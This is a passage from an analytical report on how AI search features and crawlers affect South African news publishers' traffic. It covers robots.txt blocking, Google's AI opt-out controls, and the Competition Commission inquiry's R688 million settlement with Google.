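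Traffic also fell outside South Africa. Of the 50 largest English-language news sites in the world, 42 lost traffic over the same period, with a median fall of 17%. Traffic to British news sites fell 26% in a year and traffic to American ones fell 13%, according to figures from the trade publication Press Gazette reported by TechCentral.ie. An international cause is therefore more likely than a purely local one. AI is an obvious candidate, but so are changes that Google and the social networks made worldwide.

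The crawl-to-referral ratio cannot show how many readers websites lose to AI, because it counts only the readers who came. Google's ratio was only 5 to 1 in May 2026, since it still sends people to websites through ordinary search. In the same month, according to TechnologyChecker, Google supplied 87.6% of the search referrals that Cloudflare observed, and all AI chatbots together supplied 0.29%. If AI Overviews took away a tenth of Google's referrals, websites would lose about 30 times as many visits as the chatbots send them, but Google's ratio would rise only from 5 to about 5.6. That change would be very hard to notice, as Search Engine Journal put Google's ratio between 3 and 30 during 2025.

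#### Experiments and studies on clicking

The best evidence on lost visits is a randomised experiment. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on desktop computers and observed their searches for two weeks in early 2026. A browser extension removed AI Overviews for one randomly chosen group and left Google unchanged for another. On searches that triggered an overview, showing it reduced clicks on ordinary results from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, a fall of 38%. The groups clicked at about the same rate on searches that triggered no overview, which is evidence that the overviews caused the fall. In a later analysis, they put the fall at 39.8%.

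The extension sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search service. Those who stayed in the experiment clicked through to publishers much less often than people using ordinary search. But many participants dropped out or found ways around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

Everyday browsing shows a similar gap. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,879 searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. When a result page had an AI Overview, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the overview on 1%. When a page had no overview, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

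The gap remained after the researchers allowed for each query's length and form, but they do not claim that the overviews caused it. People who see an overview may be asking simpler questions, which need fewer clicks anyway. The researchers also collected the result pages in April, weeks after the searches, so those pages may differ from what some participants saw.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found a much smaller effect on Wikipedia. Google introduced AI Overviews for all American users in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. The researchers compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French, or roughly 100 million visits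 a month.

The 38% and 5% figures contradict each other less than they appear to. Agarwal and Sen's figure covers only searches that triggered an overview. The Wikipedia figure averages over all search visits to the English edition, which gets only about 40% of its traffic from the United States, and many American searches produced no overview. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that ordinary publishers may lose more than Wikipedia does, and that the volunteers in the experiment were unusually active internet users.

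None of these studies measured South African readers or news sites in particular. The experiment also excluded phones, on which many South Africans read the news. The effect could be larger on phones, because Google may hide all of an overview's sources there until the user asks for more, as Chapekis and colleagues note.

#### Google's reply

Google maintains that AI Overviews help publishers. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, Google argues that overviews make searching easier and send people to helpful pages through links, which could increase both searching and traffic to publishers. Earlier research on news aggregators gives this argument some support. For example, traffic to Spanish publishers fell when Google News became unavailable in Spain. However, an aggregator mostly shows links, while an overview can answer the question directly.

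Google has also claimed that the clicks websites receive from pages with overviews are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen tested this by measuring how long people stayed on a site after clicking and how often they left at once, and found no difference between the groups. People with overviews also did not search more often or report a better experience. On the evidence so far, publishers get fewer clicks, and those clicks are of no higher quality, though the two-week study was too short to show whether overviews attract more people to Google over several years.

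#### How much of the fall AI Overviews could explain

AI Overviews appeared on 18% of searches in the March 2025 study and on 42% in the experiment of early 2026. If the shares were the same in South Africa and each overview reduced clicks by 38%, clicks from Google would have fallen by about 10% over the year. A site that got 40% of its page views from Google Search, an invented share, would have lost about 4% of its page views, or a fifth of the reported decline.

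This calculation is rough because the two studies used different samples, and searches for news may trigger overviews more or less often than other searches. It also leaves out AI Mode and people who ask a chatbot instead of searching. The UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which adopting a chatbot led people to make fewer web searches, a drop that studies of Google's result pages would not detect.

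Publishers' own records suggest larger losses from search. In the Chartbeat data that Axios reported, page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, and those from Google Discover, its feed of suggested articles, fell by 15%. A survey by Digital Content Next, an American trade body, found a median fall of 10% in Google Search referrals over eight weeks in mid-2025 compared with a year earlier, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). A 34% loss of search traffic would by itself have cut the invented site's page views by nearly 14%. But these figures include falls from all causes, such as changes in how Google ranks news.

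Social networks are another likely cause. The Press Council of South Africa's *Commission seeks ‘win-win solutions’ for news market* (2025) lists evidence before the Inquiry that Meta and X had reduced visits to news sites by giving less prominence to posts with links. According to Markovitz's *Media and Digital Platforms Inquiry final report* (2025), the Inquiry acknowledged the harm in its final report but imposed no remedy for it.

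Readers' tastes may have changed as well. Techpoint Africa quotes Pandu, a commentator in Nigeria, who attributes most of the decline to a preference for first-hand accounts and says people now add "Reddit" to their searches. A new paywall can also reduce page views, even if it increases a publisher's income.

A South African publisher could use its existing records to investigate whether AI Overviews have reduced its readership. It could sort its lost page views by source, such as Google Search, Discover, social networks and direct visits, because AI Overviews can directly reduce only visits from Google Search. It could then compare clicks from searches that now produce an overview with clicks from similar searches that do not. If clicks fell much further on the searches with overviews, the publisher would have evidence of lost readers, which a crawl-to-referral ratio cannot provide.

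## Deciding which crawlers to refuse

A company that can fetch every article for free has little reason to pay for any of them, so a publisher that wants a fee has to be able to withhold its pages. According to McMahon, the travel publication Skift found that OpenAI was making about 50,000 scrapes a day, which led to about 20 page views, and it blocked some crawlers. Skift's chief product officer, Jason Clampet, said the idea was to learn how much scraping was going on and then propose a deal.

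Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reasoned similarly in June 2026, when it ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI features. The CMA said this would put news organisations in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google.

Refusing a crawler gives a publisher leverage only if the AI company does not already have the text and cannot easily get it elsewhere. A refusal does not remove old articles from a trained model, and if five other sites carry the same agency report, the company loses almost nothing when one site blocks its crawler. Publishers therefore have the most leverage with new, original reporting.

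### A robots.txt file, line by line

The simplest way to refuse a crawler is robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the publisher's site. A publisher that accepts AI search but refuses training might write this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /investigations/

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
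Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first three lines name OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers and Google-Extended, which Google offers in place of a separate training crawler. "Disallow: /" covers every address on the site. The second group lets OpenAI's search crawler fetch everything except the investigations section.

The asterisk stands for every crawler the file does not name. Because OAI-SearchBot has its own group, it does not follow the rules under the asterisk, so it may fetch the drafts. To prevent this, the publisher would have to repeat the last line in OAI-SearchBot's group.

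The Content-Signal line, a newer proposal from Cloudflare, tells crawlers how they may use a page after fetching it, in this case for search but not for training. A third signal, ai-input, covers use in AI answers. Few publishers have adopted it. *robots.txt — Content-Signal*, from the news technical standards body IPTC, lists 21 out of 502.

Nothing on the server enforces these lines. *terms.txt* (2026), a paper that proposes a protocol for consent and payment, describes robots.txt as a preference signal that has to serve as a licensing system. A publisher also has to know a crawler's name to refuse it by name. Lucky Gunasekara of Miso.AI told McMahon that most publishers blocked about 15 AI bots, a fifth of the number he thought they should block.

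Some crawlers have several purposes, so a publisher that refuses one to prevent training may also disappear from a search service. These crawlers make more than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare classifies, according to *terms.txt*.

### Enforcing a refusal

A publisher can also program its server or delivery network to answer unwanted requests with a 403 error instead of the article. This stops a crawler that ignores robots.txt, provided the network recognises it. Large networks have an advantage in recognising crawlers because they can compare a visitor's behaviour across many sites. Cloudflare offers the block as a single switch, and McMahon reports that more than 800,000 websites had turned on the strictest version.

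Many South African publishers may already have the software needed to refuse crawlers. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found a web application firewall, a filter that refuses requests according to set rules, on 93.2% of 1,111 South African sites. Only 12.6% limited how many requests a visitor could make in a given time, well below the global level. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, surveyed sites of all kinds, so its figures may not hold for news sites.

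A paywall protects an article only if the server withholds the text from everyone who has not logged in. Some publishers loosen their paywalls so that search engines can read the articles, and others send the whole text and hide it with a script that a crawler can ignore. Clampet tested several chatbots and found that some reproduced Skift's paywalled material. Their crawlers may have got through the paywall, or they may have found copies that someone else had made.

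The server can also answer a crawler with a request for payment. TollBit provides this service to more than 1,100 media companies. The publisher sets a rate and the AI company pays it, along with a transaction fee to TollBit. However, the crawler can leave, or come back using the name of an ordinary browser.

| Method | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Crawlers whose operators choose to obey | Any crawler that ignores the file |
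| Server or network block | Crawlers it recognises, obedient or not | Crawlers that pass for readers |
| Strict paywall | Anyone without a login | Subscribers' accounts, and copies on other sites |
| Payment request | Free access by crawlers it recognises | Crawlers that pass for readers |

### Whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) compared how bots responded to three rules: a request to slow down, a limit on which pages they could fetch, and a ban on the whole site. A bot that obeyed the ban would fetch only robots.txt, so the researchers measured compliance with it by the share of each bot's requests that went to that file. Bots complied most with the request to slow down and least with the ban, which is the rule a publisher seeking payment most needs.

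The large AI companies complied better than this suggests. GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot all made notable efforts to comply with each rule. AI search crawlers and assistants complied more than any other category except search-marketing crawlers.

Sellers of monitoring tools report worse behaviour. According to McMahon, TollBit measured a 40% rise in unauthorised scraping from one quarter to the next. Gunasekara estimated that Perplexity violated robots.txt for 15% to 20% of articles and 65% to 77% of homepage news. Perplexity has since changed its agreements with outside crawlers. Both sellers benefit when publishers distrust robots.txt.

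A publisher can test for itself whether crawlers obey a rule by adding the rule, waiting a few days for crawlers to read it, and then searching its log for verified requests for the forbidden pages. It may need to treat user-triggered fetches separately, because a company can argue that fetching a page at a person's request is not crawling.

Robots.txt is most useful against companies that identify their crawlers and have a reputation to protect. These companies are also the most likely to sign a licence, so refusing their crawlers this way may be enough to start a negotiation, even though it doesn't stop anonymous scrapers.

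### What South African news sites refuse

*The Protocol Gap: South Africa*, published in September 2026, is the fullest study of how the country's news sites use robots.txt. According to Davis, it is the work of the International Fund for Public Interest Media, the Journalism Relay Project, and the Gordon Institute of Business Science's Media Leadership Think Tank. They examined the robots.txt files of 263 sites.

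The researchers found a robots.txt file on 74.1% of the sites, or about 195. Only 30.4%, or about 80, explicitly blocked at least one AI crawler. That leaves about 115 sites with a file that did not explicitly block any, and about 68 with no file. A publisher may have a file without having thought about AI, because WordPress creates a basic one automatically.

The share that blocked had been 29.7% in December 2025. If the sample was the same size, the increase amounts to two sites.

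The 30.4% figure could overstate or understate how widely sites refuse crawlers. It counts a site that refuses one obscure crawler the same as one that refuses dozens, and it omits any site that blocks crawlers at the server without naming them in robots.txt.

#### Brazil and richer countries

Brazilian news sites refuse AI crawlers much less often than South African ones. The Brazilian edition of *The Protocol Gap* found that 7.2% blocked at least one in November 2025, although 75% had a robots.txt file. Almost the same share of sites had the file in both countries, so the difference comes from what publishers wrote in it.

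The comparison with richer countries is weaker. Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate* puts the South African rate at barely half the 2023 rate for leading publishers in the Global North. That older figure comes from the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*, which covered the 15 most widely used online news sources in each country it studied. The South African sample includes community papers and other small outlets. Comparing only the largest South African sites with their foreign counterparts would probably show a smaller gap.

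#### Large and small publishers

Daily Maverick reports that the great majority of sites able to block AI crawlers are large and well resourced. Community, independent and African-language outlets, which make up most of the sample, remain almost entirely exposed to the crawlers. Neither its summary nor Davis's article gives a blocking rate for each group, so the size of the gap is unclear.

The study attributes the divide partly to differences in money and technical skill, and partly to how much each publisher depends on Google and other platforms for readers. A trade association could fairly easily fix the first problem for robots.txt by sending its members a file to copy. Dependence on platforms is harder to fix. Ompha Tshamano of the Media Leadership Think Tank said that some publishers stay open to AI crawlers as a "strategic trade-off", whatever they think of unpaid collection. Some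 of the 183 or so sites that block nothing are therefore open by choice, while others belong to publishers that never considered the question.

Sérgio Spagnuolo of the Journalism Relay Project argued that even an unenforceable rule is worth having because it records that the publisher did not consent. That record may matter in court.

### The problem of refusing Google

Google can train a model on an article or have the model base an answer on it when someone searches, which engineers call grounding. Google-Extended covers Gemini training, grounding in the Gemini app, and grounding in a service that Google sells to developers, but not grounding in Google Search.

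AI Overviews are part of Google Search, so Google-Extended does not affect them. A newspaper that disallows Google-Extended can keep its stories out of future training, but AI Overviews can still summarise them.

Until 2026, a publisher could keep a page out of AI Overviews only by giving up something in ordinary search. The "nosnippet" instruction removed the page from the overviews but also deleted the text preview under its ordinary link. The "noindex" instruction removed the page from Google Search altogether. Davis calls giving up ordinary search "a potentially ruinous option" for a publisher that gets much of its audience from Google.

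#### What changed in 2026

In January, the CMA proposed that Google let websites refuse its Search AI features separately. Google said it was already exploring such a control, but in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* it said any new control must avoid "breaking Search" for people who want information quickly. The CMA made the requirement binding on 3 June, and Google began testing a control in Britain the same day.

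Google extended the control to all websites worldwide on 31 August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026), so South African publishers can now opt out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search. *The Protocol Gap: South Africa* appeared after that date, but Davis reports that it still warned publishers they might have to leave search to do so.

| Google control | What it stops | Effect on ordinary search |
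|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | Gemini training, and grounding outside Search | None |
| nosnippet | Use of the page in AI Overviews | The link loses its text preview |
| noindex | Any appearance in Google Search | The page disappears |
| Search generative AI control | Links and grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features | None, according to Google |

Google's *Search generative AI control* states that the new setting does not affect training or ranking elsewhere in Search. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) forbids Google to demote sites for using it. But the CMA's powers concern search services linked to Britain, so publishers have to rely mainly on Google's promise for searches made in South Africa.

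#### What leaving AI Overviews still costs

A publisher that opts out loses its links in the AI features, but Google warns that the features will still show content from other sites, which may resemble the publisher's own. This limits what a publisher gains by refusing alone. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people clicked more when the AI Overview disappeared. Opting out doesn't make it disappear, and readers may get the same facts from a competitor's article.

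The control also covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features together. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* cites a finding by NewzDash, which sells tracking tools to publishers. Among American trending-news results with a Top Stories box, 15.5% had the box inside an AI Overview. NewzDash's chief executive, John Shehata, thinks a publisher that opts out would probably lose its place in those boxes. Google has not confirmed this, and NewzDash has not published its sample size.

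Shepard, a search-marketing specialist, opted one site out of Google's AI search features for 28 days (*We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, 2026). He reports that the site disappeared from those features within an hour but kept its first place in the ordinary results for a search he checked. He compared total clicks with and without the AI features and estimated that the features had supplied about 21% of the site's clicks from Google. He attributed another 2% to people who clicked an ordinary link after seeing the site in an AI answer.

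These percentages are based on very few clicks, so ordinary variation in traffic could change them substantially. The site had appeared in AI features 500 to 1,000 times a day, and Shepard estimated that 0.9% of those appearances led to a click, or five to nine clicks a day. Shepard had also worked to get the site cited in AI answers, and he cautions against applying its figures to other sites.

#### Click data since 1 December

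For three months after Google's AI opt-out became available worldwide, publishers could see how often their pages appeared in Google's AI features but not how often anyone clicked on them. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the British site Trusted Reviews, said "Everyone is holding off", according to *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

Google began adding the clicks to Search Console, its free tool for site owners, on 1 December, according to *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026). The CMA had required Google to do this by 3 December for British publishers only, but Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026) reports that Google gave the data to publishers worldwide.

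The first results are mixed. Google says that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features get a higher click rate there than in Search overall. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026), a publishing consultant reports that most of the sites he checked did not, though he does not consider them a fair sample. Every site appeared more often in Search's AI features in the second of the two periods he compared, but click rates fell on most. The reports also cannot show how many readers would have visited without the AI features.

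A South African publisher can now test the control on part of its site, because Google lets site owners apply it to a single folder, such as the sport section. The publisher could exclude that section for a month and compare the section's total Google clicks with those of similar sections that stayed in. Controls for individual pages should follow by March 2027.

### What happens to traffic after blocking

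*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) examines 30 large news sites, including CNN, the BBC and the New York Times. Of these, 24 blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt at some point, and most of the blocking began in mid-to-late 2023.

Zhao and Berman compared the change in visits at sites that had just blocked crawlers with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not. If visits fell by 9% in the first group and 2% in the second, for example, they would attribute the difference of seven percentage points to blocking. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the blocks. Their similar trends before the blocks support this assumption.

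They estimated that blocking reduced weekly visits by about 7% within six weeks. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only one was precise enough to rule out no effect. One source was a panel that recorded what people in American households browsed, so the fall probably included human visits, not just bots. The estimates stayed negative but became statistically insignificant after about 20 weeks.

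The cause is also uncertain. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But in 2023 chatbots mostly answered from models that had already finished training, and blocking a crawler could not remove a publisher from those models. Fewer mentions therefore seem unlikely to explain a 7% fall in a large newspaper's visits within six weeks.

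Zhao and Berman found no clear loss of traffic for smaller publishers. For sites ranked 101st to 500th, they estimated a gain of about 2%, with a plausible range from a 9% loss to a 14% gain. Most South African news sites are far smaller than the main 30, so this result is probably the more relevant one, though traffic estimates for small sites are less reliable.

The study covers the period before Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024. During that period, AI services sent very few readers to news sites. The study also dates blocking from the first time a publisher blocks any AI crawler, so it cannot show whether refusing a search crawler harms publishers more than refusing a training crawler.

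### Staying open or blocking

The argument for allowing AI crawlers is that publishers should be where their readers are. Carly Steven of the Daily Mail made this point about Google's AI features, according to Abu-Fadel. McMahon reports that Politico redesigned its European site to be as readable to AI crawlers as possible. Allowing them may suit a publisher that wants influence or name recognition more than page views. It also makes sense for stories that many competitors carry, since an AI service will answer questions about those stories even if one publisher blocks it.

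Blocking makes more sense for a publisher that sells subscriptions or does original investigations, because an AI answer can replace the product it sells. Blocking also reduces the cost of serving crawlers and gives the publisher something to offer in a negotiation. Zhao and Berman acknowledge that some publishers may accept a short-term loss of traffic for this reason. But a small publisher that blocks alone may go unnoticed. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers on AI standards, also argues that Google aims to send just enough traffic to keep publishers from demanding other terms.

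Publishers can block some crawlers and allow others. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent*, an analysis of large publishers, found that 39 fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but only 16 fully blocked OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler. Blocking training crawlers while allowing search crawlers is a sensible starting point for a South African publisher that wants a fee, because crawling for training sends no readers back. Blocking GPTBot but not OAI-SearchBot should also stop OpenAI from using a single crawl for both purposes.

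| Purpose | What refusal may cost | Starting point | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawl, such as GPTBot or ClaudeBot | Mentions in future models' answers | Refuse until the company pays | robots.txt, then a server block if the crawler ignores it |
| Search crawl, such as OAI-SearchBot | Links in AI answers | Allow, and reconsider if few readers arrive | robots.txt |
| User-triggered fetch, such as ChatGPT-User | A visit from someone waiting for an answer | Allow for free articles, refuse or charge for exclusive ones | Server or network rules |
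| Google's Gemini training | Nothing in ordinary search, but also links in the Gemini app | Refuse if those links bring few readers | Google-Extended |
| Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | Links there, and possibly some Top Stories places | Check the click data, then test one section | Search Console |
| Search and training combined, such as Applebot or BingBot | Readers from that company's search service | Allow if it sends a useful number of readers | robots.txt |
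| Unknown purpose, from an unverified crawler | Some real readers, if the block is too broad | Refuse | Server or network rules |

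## What the competition inquiry gave publishers

Publishers can refuse crawlers, but this does not oblige AI companies to pay. In 2024, SANEF asked the Competition Commission to consider getting the large technology companies to pay. The Inquiry ended with R688 million from Google and duties on AI controls, but no AI licensing fee.

### What a market inquiry can order

A market inquiry examines how a whole market works, unlike a prosecution of one company for breaking the law. The Competition Act requires the Commission to decide whether anything about the market harms competition. It must also consider the effect on small and medium businesses and on firms owned or controlled by historically disadvantaged people, according to the text on Acts Online. Both duties matter here because most South African news publishers are small.

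If the Commission finds harm, section 43D of the Act, set out in Acts Online's *Duty to remedy adverse effects on competition*, allows it to "remedy, mitigate or prevent" that harm. Amendments from a 2018 Bill made such decisions binding on the companies concerned, according to Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Competition Amendment Bill signed into law*. A company can appeal to the Competition Tribunal. To break up a company, the Commission has to ask the Tribunal for an order.

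The Commission can also make recommendations, for example that a minister change a law or regulation. Nobody has to follow them.

An official list of questions and answers that accompanied the final report confused remedial actions with recommendations. According to Daily Maverick's *Competition Commission report on Big Tech and media offers scant hope*, the answer to a question about how the Commission could enforce remedial actions was that "recommendations are not enforceable". That is true of recommendations, but remedial actions can be enforced. According to Markovitz, each company files a yearly affidavit confirming that it has complied, and it must give 20 days' written notice before changing or ending a remedy. The Commission can take persistent failures to the Tribunal, which can issue orders and penalties.

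The Commission's remedies have to address harm to competition. To set a fee, it would have needed to show that unpaid copying harmed competition and that payment was a suitable remedy. It could not set one simply by ruling that training a model on an article infringes copyright.

### From the launch to the final report

The Competition Commission of South Africa opened the Inquiry on 17 October 2023. According to its *Publication of the Final Report and Decision* (2025), the Inquiry covered search engines, social networks, generative AI, broadcasters and the technology used to sell online advertising. It also covered foreign companies whose services have an economic effect in South Africa, which included all the large AI companies.

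The Commission held public hearings in March 2024 and closed hearings between June and August. It surveyed consumers that October and published its provisional report on 24 February 2025. It then took written submissions, and from August to October it discussed its final findings and remedies with the companies and other interested parties. Most of the companies had therefore agreed to their remedies before the final report appeared on 13 November.

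### What the Inquiry found about AI

The Inquiry found that AI companies had taken online news without paying for it, both to train models and to answer users' questions, according to Bizcommunity's *MDPMI report released; Google commits R688m to SA media*. In a passage that Bird quotes, the Inquiry also found, based on the information then available to it, that South African news was probably "a very small fraction of the total training dataset".

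An AI company could use the second finding to argue for a very small fee, because South African publishers would receive almost nothing if it paid for training text by volume. Publishers could reply that volume is a poor measure of value, since a few local papers may be the only source for what a town council decided. The finding also applies only to training. To answer a question about this morning's power cuts in Polokwane, an AI service has to fetch today's articles, and few foreign publishers will have written any.

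The Inquiry thought South African publishers were unlikely to sell licences individually. AI companies had little interest in local deals, partly because South African publishers are small. The Inquiry thought selling collectively might help. It also expected chatbots to favour the global media groups that had deals, so a South African publisher that allowed AI crawlers could end up with no fee and few readers.

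The Inquiry found that visits to publishers' sites from Google had fallen sharply as people read AI summaries or stayed on Google's own pages. It also found that Google's ranking favoured large foreign outlets over local and African-language ones. It estimated that news made up 5% to 10% of Google searches. It counted slightly under two million referrals from chatbots in five months, so publishers had little reason to expect chatbots to replace the lost visits.

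In its provisional report, the Inquiry partly blamed the unpaid copying on publishers' lack of knowledge. AI companies could take articles unless a publisher objected, and the Inquiry, as quoted by The Citizen, called South African publishers "either ill-informed or ill-equipped" to protect their work. It added that restricting access would put them in a better position to negotiate. In its final report, it also found that small and community publishers often lacked the skills to opt out. This explains why the remedies include so much training. But training can only teach publishers to refuse crawlers, and the Inquiry had also found that AI companies had little interest in buying content.

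### What the Commission first proposed

The provisional report proposed much larger payments. Google would pay R300 million to R500 million a year for three to five years. If Google and the other companies did not agree to remedies, the Commission might impose a levy of 5% to 10% on search, social media and AI companies, according to the Press Council of South Africa. James Hodge, who chaired the Inquiry, called the levy "the only alternative that we can see" if talks failed, the Mail & Guardian reported.

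The levy was the only proposal in these accounts that would have made AI companies as a group pay. It would have taken a share of each company's revenue for a common fund, regardless of which articles the company used, so it would not have been a licensing fee.

The first option for AI was to let publishers opt out of training and scraping. Daily Maverick reported at the time that the Commission did not expect compliance to be easy, because most of the companies were American and the US government was unlikely to sympathise. According to the law firm Deneys, the provisional report also proposed that Meta and X stop demoting posts with links, and that YouTube give local publishers 70% of the revenue it shared with them.

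#### Google's response

Google rejected most of this. In *A sustainable future for South African news requires innovation and collaboration*, it said that the Commission's changes to its AI products would "break innovative features like AI Overviews and Gemini". It called the levy a harmful trade barrier and said that giving local news preference in search would limit what people could read. It also objected that the Commission was placing all the responsibility on one company.

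Google's main argument was that South African news publishers already gained far more from Google than Google gained from news. It said it had sent them 545 million clicks in 2023, worth an estimated R350 million to them, or about 64 cents a click. It said it had earned less than R19 million that year from advertisements beside news searches.

The Inquiry counted value differently, arguing that news brings people to Google, which then earns money from their other searches. For example, someone who checks the rugby score may see no advertisements, then see several when they later search for car insurance. Google's R19 million figure leaves out revenue from that later search, and Google denied that news had any measurable effect on its overall revenue. Both figures date from 2023, before Google introduced AI Overviews, so they cannot show whether the exchange is still as favourable to publishers.

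Google also made a formal submission, and the Commission published the non-confidential version in May 2025. Six months later, Google agreed to pay an average of R137.6 million a year, about seven times the R19 million in advertising income that it had attributed to news searches. That does not prove the R19 million figure wrong, since Google may have wanted to avoid a larger payment, a levy or changes to its products.

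### What the final report kept and dropped

| Subject | Provisional report, February 2025 | Final report, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by Google | R300 million to R500 million a year | R688 million over five years |
| Payment by AI companies | A levy of 5% to 10% if talks failed | None |
| Training and scraping | An opt-out for publishers | The controls available in the EU, with training twice a year |
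| Local news in Google Search | Changes to the ranking algorithm | A tool that lets users choose preferred sources |
| Posts with links on Meta and X | An end to demotion | Workshops and other support |

The final report does not mention the levy, so the explanations for its disappearance come from outside observers. *A Pragmatic Win, Not a Structural Fix* (Markovitz, 2025) attributes it to American executive orders that threatened countries with retaliation for digital taxes, and to constraints at South Africa's Treasury. Daily Maverick adds that in August 2025 President Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies. South Africa was still trying to settle its trade terms with the United States. The explanation is plausible, though the Commission's success in getting money from Google would also have weakened the case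 for a levy.

Markovitz thinks the Commission dropped the issue of link demotion because an order would have required it to supervise Meta's and X's ranking systems continuously. The companies would probably also have gone to court.

The Commission was cautious about advertising technology because, it said, remedies imposed "piecemeal" in South Africa were unlikely to be effective. It therefore required Google to extend certain EU and American remedies to South Africa. The AI remedy takes the same approach by giving publishers whatever controls the EU has obtained. Those controls concern refusal, so South African publishers gained better ways to refuse the use of their content but no payment scheme. Markovitz says that licensing and compensation for training data will have to wait for legislation.

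SANEF welcomed the outcome, saying the settlement delivered money and protections immediately, without "long and costly court battles that the sector cannot afford", according to The African Mirror. Markovitz makes the same point in nearly the same words. His view is not independent of SANEF's, because he sits on a SANEF subcommittee and his think tank belonged to the alliance that SANEF led at the Inquiry.

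### Where Google's R688 million goes

Google's package runs for five years. Markovitz gives the fullest breakdown:

| Part of the package | Payments | Total | For whom |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Google News Showcase | R71 million a year for five years | R355 million | National publishers and the SABC, the public broadcaster |
| AI Innovation Fund | R45 million a year for three years | R135 million | Mainstream media |
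| Digital News Transformation Fund | R38 million a year for three years | R114 million | Small and community media |
| Matching grants through the same fund | R19 million a year for the next two years | R38 million | Small and community media |
| Training | R11.6 million over three years | R11.6 million | The whole industry |
| **Listed items** | | **R653.6 million** | |

Together, the items fall R34.4 million short of the announced total. TechCentral said its own, shorter list was incomplete, so the difference may be smaller items that neither account describes.

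About 71% of the R688 million goes to national and mainstream media through Showcase and the AI Innovation Fund. Small and community media get about 22% through the Digital News Transformation Fund, even though they make up most of the country's news outlets.

Google committed the fund's first R114 million in 2024, before the Inquiry reached its findings. Without that money, the package is worth at most R574 million, or about R115 million a year. The fund's next R38 million is in matching grants, which normally require someone else to contribute too.

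The funding averages R137.6 million a year but falls over time. If all the programmes start together, the listed items come to about R158 million in each of the first three years and R90 million in each of the last two. Even the higher figure is little more than half of the R300 million a year that the Commission had proposed as a minimum.

#### Who qualifies

Each programme has its own audience, but several of the largest benefits also require membership of the Press Council or the Broadcasting Complaints Commission of South Africa. These bodies hear public complaints against their members. The requirement applies to Showcase, training programmes and some of the AI protections. Markovitz considers it a major win for the SANEF-led alliance, which wanted platform money to support accountable journalism.

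The rule keeps money away from sites that publish invented stories, but it also excludes any genuine local paper that has not joined. The package gives no money to the two complaints bodies. Markovitz warns that they are financially fragile and that the eligibility system would become unstable if either collapsed.

#### Cash, support and what Google has paid

Showcase is the part of the package closest to ordinary income, because Google pays publishers for content that appears in the programme. The AI Innovation Fund and the Digital News Transformation Fund give grants instead. A publisher that wins a grant for a new app generally has to spend it on the app and cannot use it to keep a court reporter on staff. The R11.6 million for training pays for teaching, so newsrooms are likely to receive little of it directly.

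Outside these programmes, Google agreed to share better audience data with publishers, help them make their websites faster, and provide a toolkit for selling single articles through small payments. It also agreed to set up an experimental innovation forum for African publishers.

By June 2026, the Digital News Transformation Fund had distributed R10.7 million, about 9% of its first R114 million. The distributed money came from a commitment Google had made before the settlement. No totals for Showcase or the AI Innovation Fund had surfaced by early December 2026, so the public record doesn't show how much of the new money publishers have received. The yearly affidavits should show the Commission whether Google is paying on schedule.

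#### Whether any of it is a fee for AI use

The Commission described part of the package as "content licensing", according to The Star's *What are the key remedies in South Africa's antitrust probe involving Google?* (2025). Google's own account does not use that term. In *Targeted investments to support the South African news industry*, Makwane calls the package a "support plan" and says it is consistent with what Google does for news partners elsewhere.

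"Content licensing" most likely refers to Showcase, since the other listed items are grants and training. Through Showcase, Google pays to display a publisher's content in one of its news products. The published breakdown does not indicate that the payment also covers training Gemini or using articles in AI Overviews. Individual contracts might deal with AI, so a publisher should check what rights it gives Google before signing one.

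The AI Innovation Fund pays newsrooms to adopt AI but does not compensate them when AI companies use their work. A publisher could receive a grant to build an archive search tool while Google used that archive in AI answers without paying for it.

On this evidence, none of the R688 million is a fee for AI use, but the payment shows that Google will pay South African publishers when a regulator applies enough pressure. It is less useful for pricing an AI licence, because Google paid for several things together and neither side has published a value for any AI rights.

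### What the companies promised on AI controls

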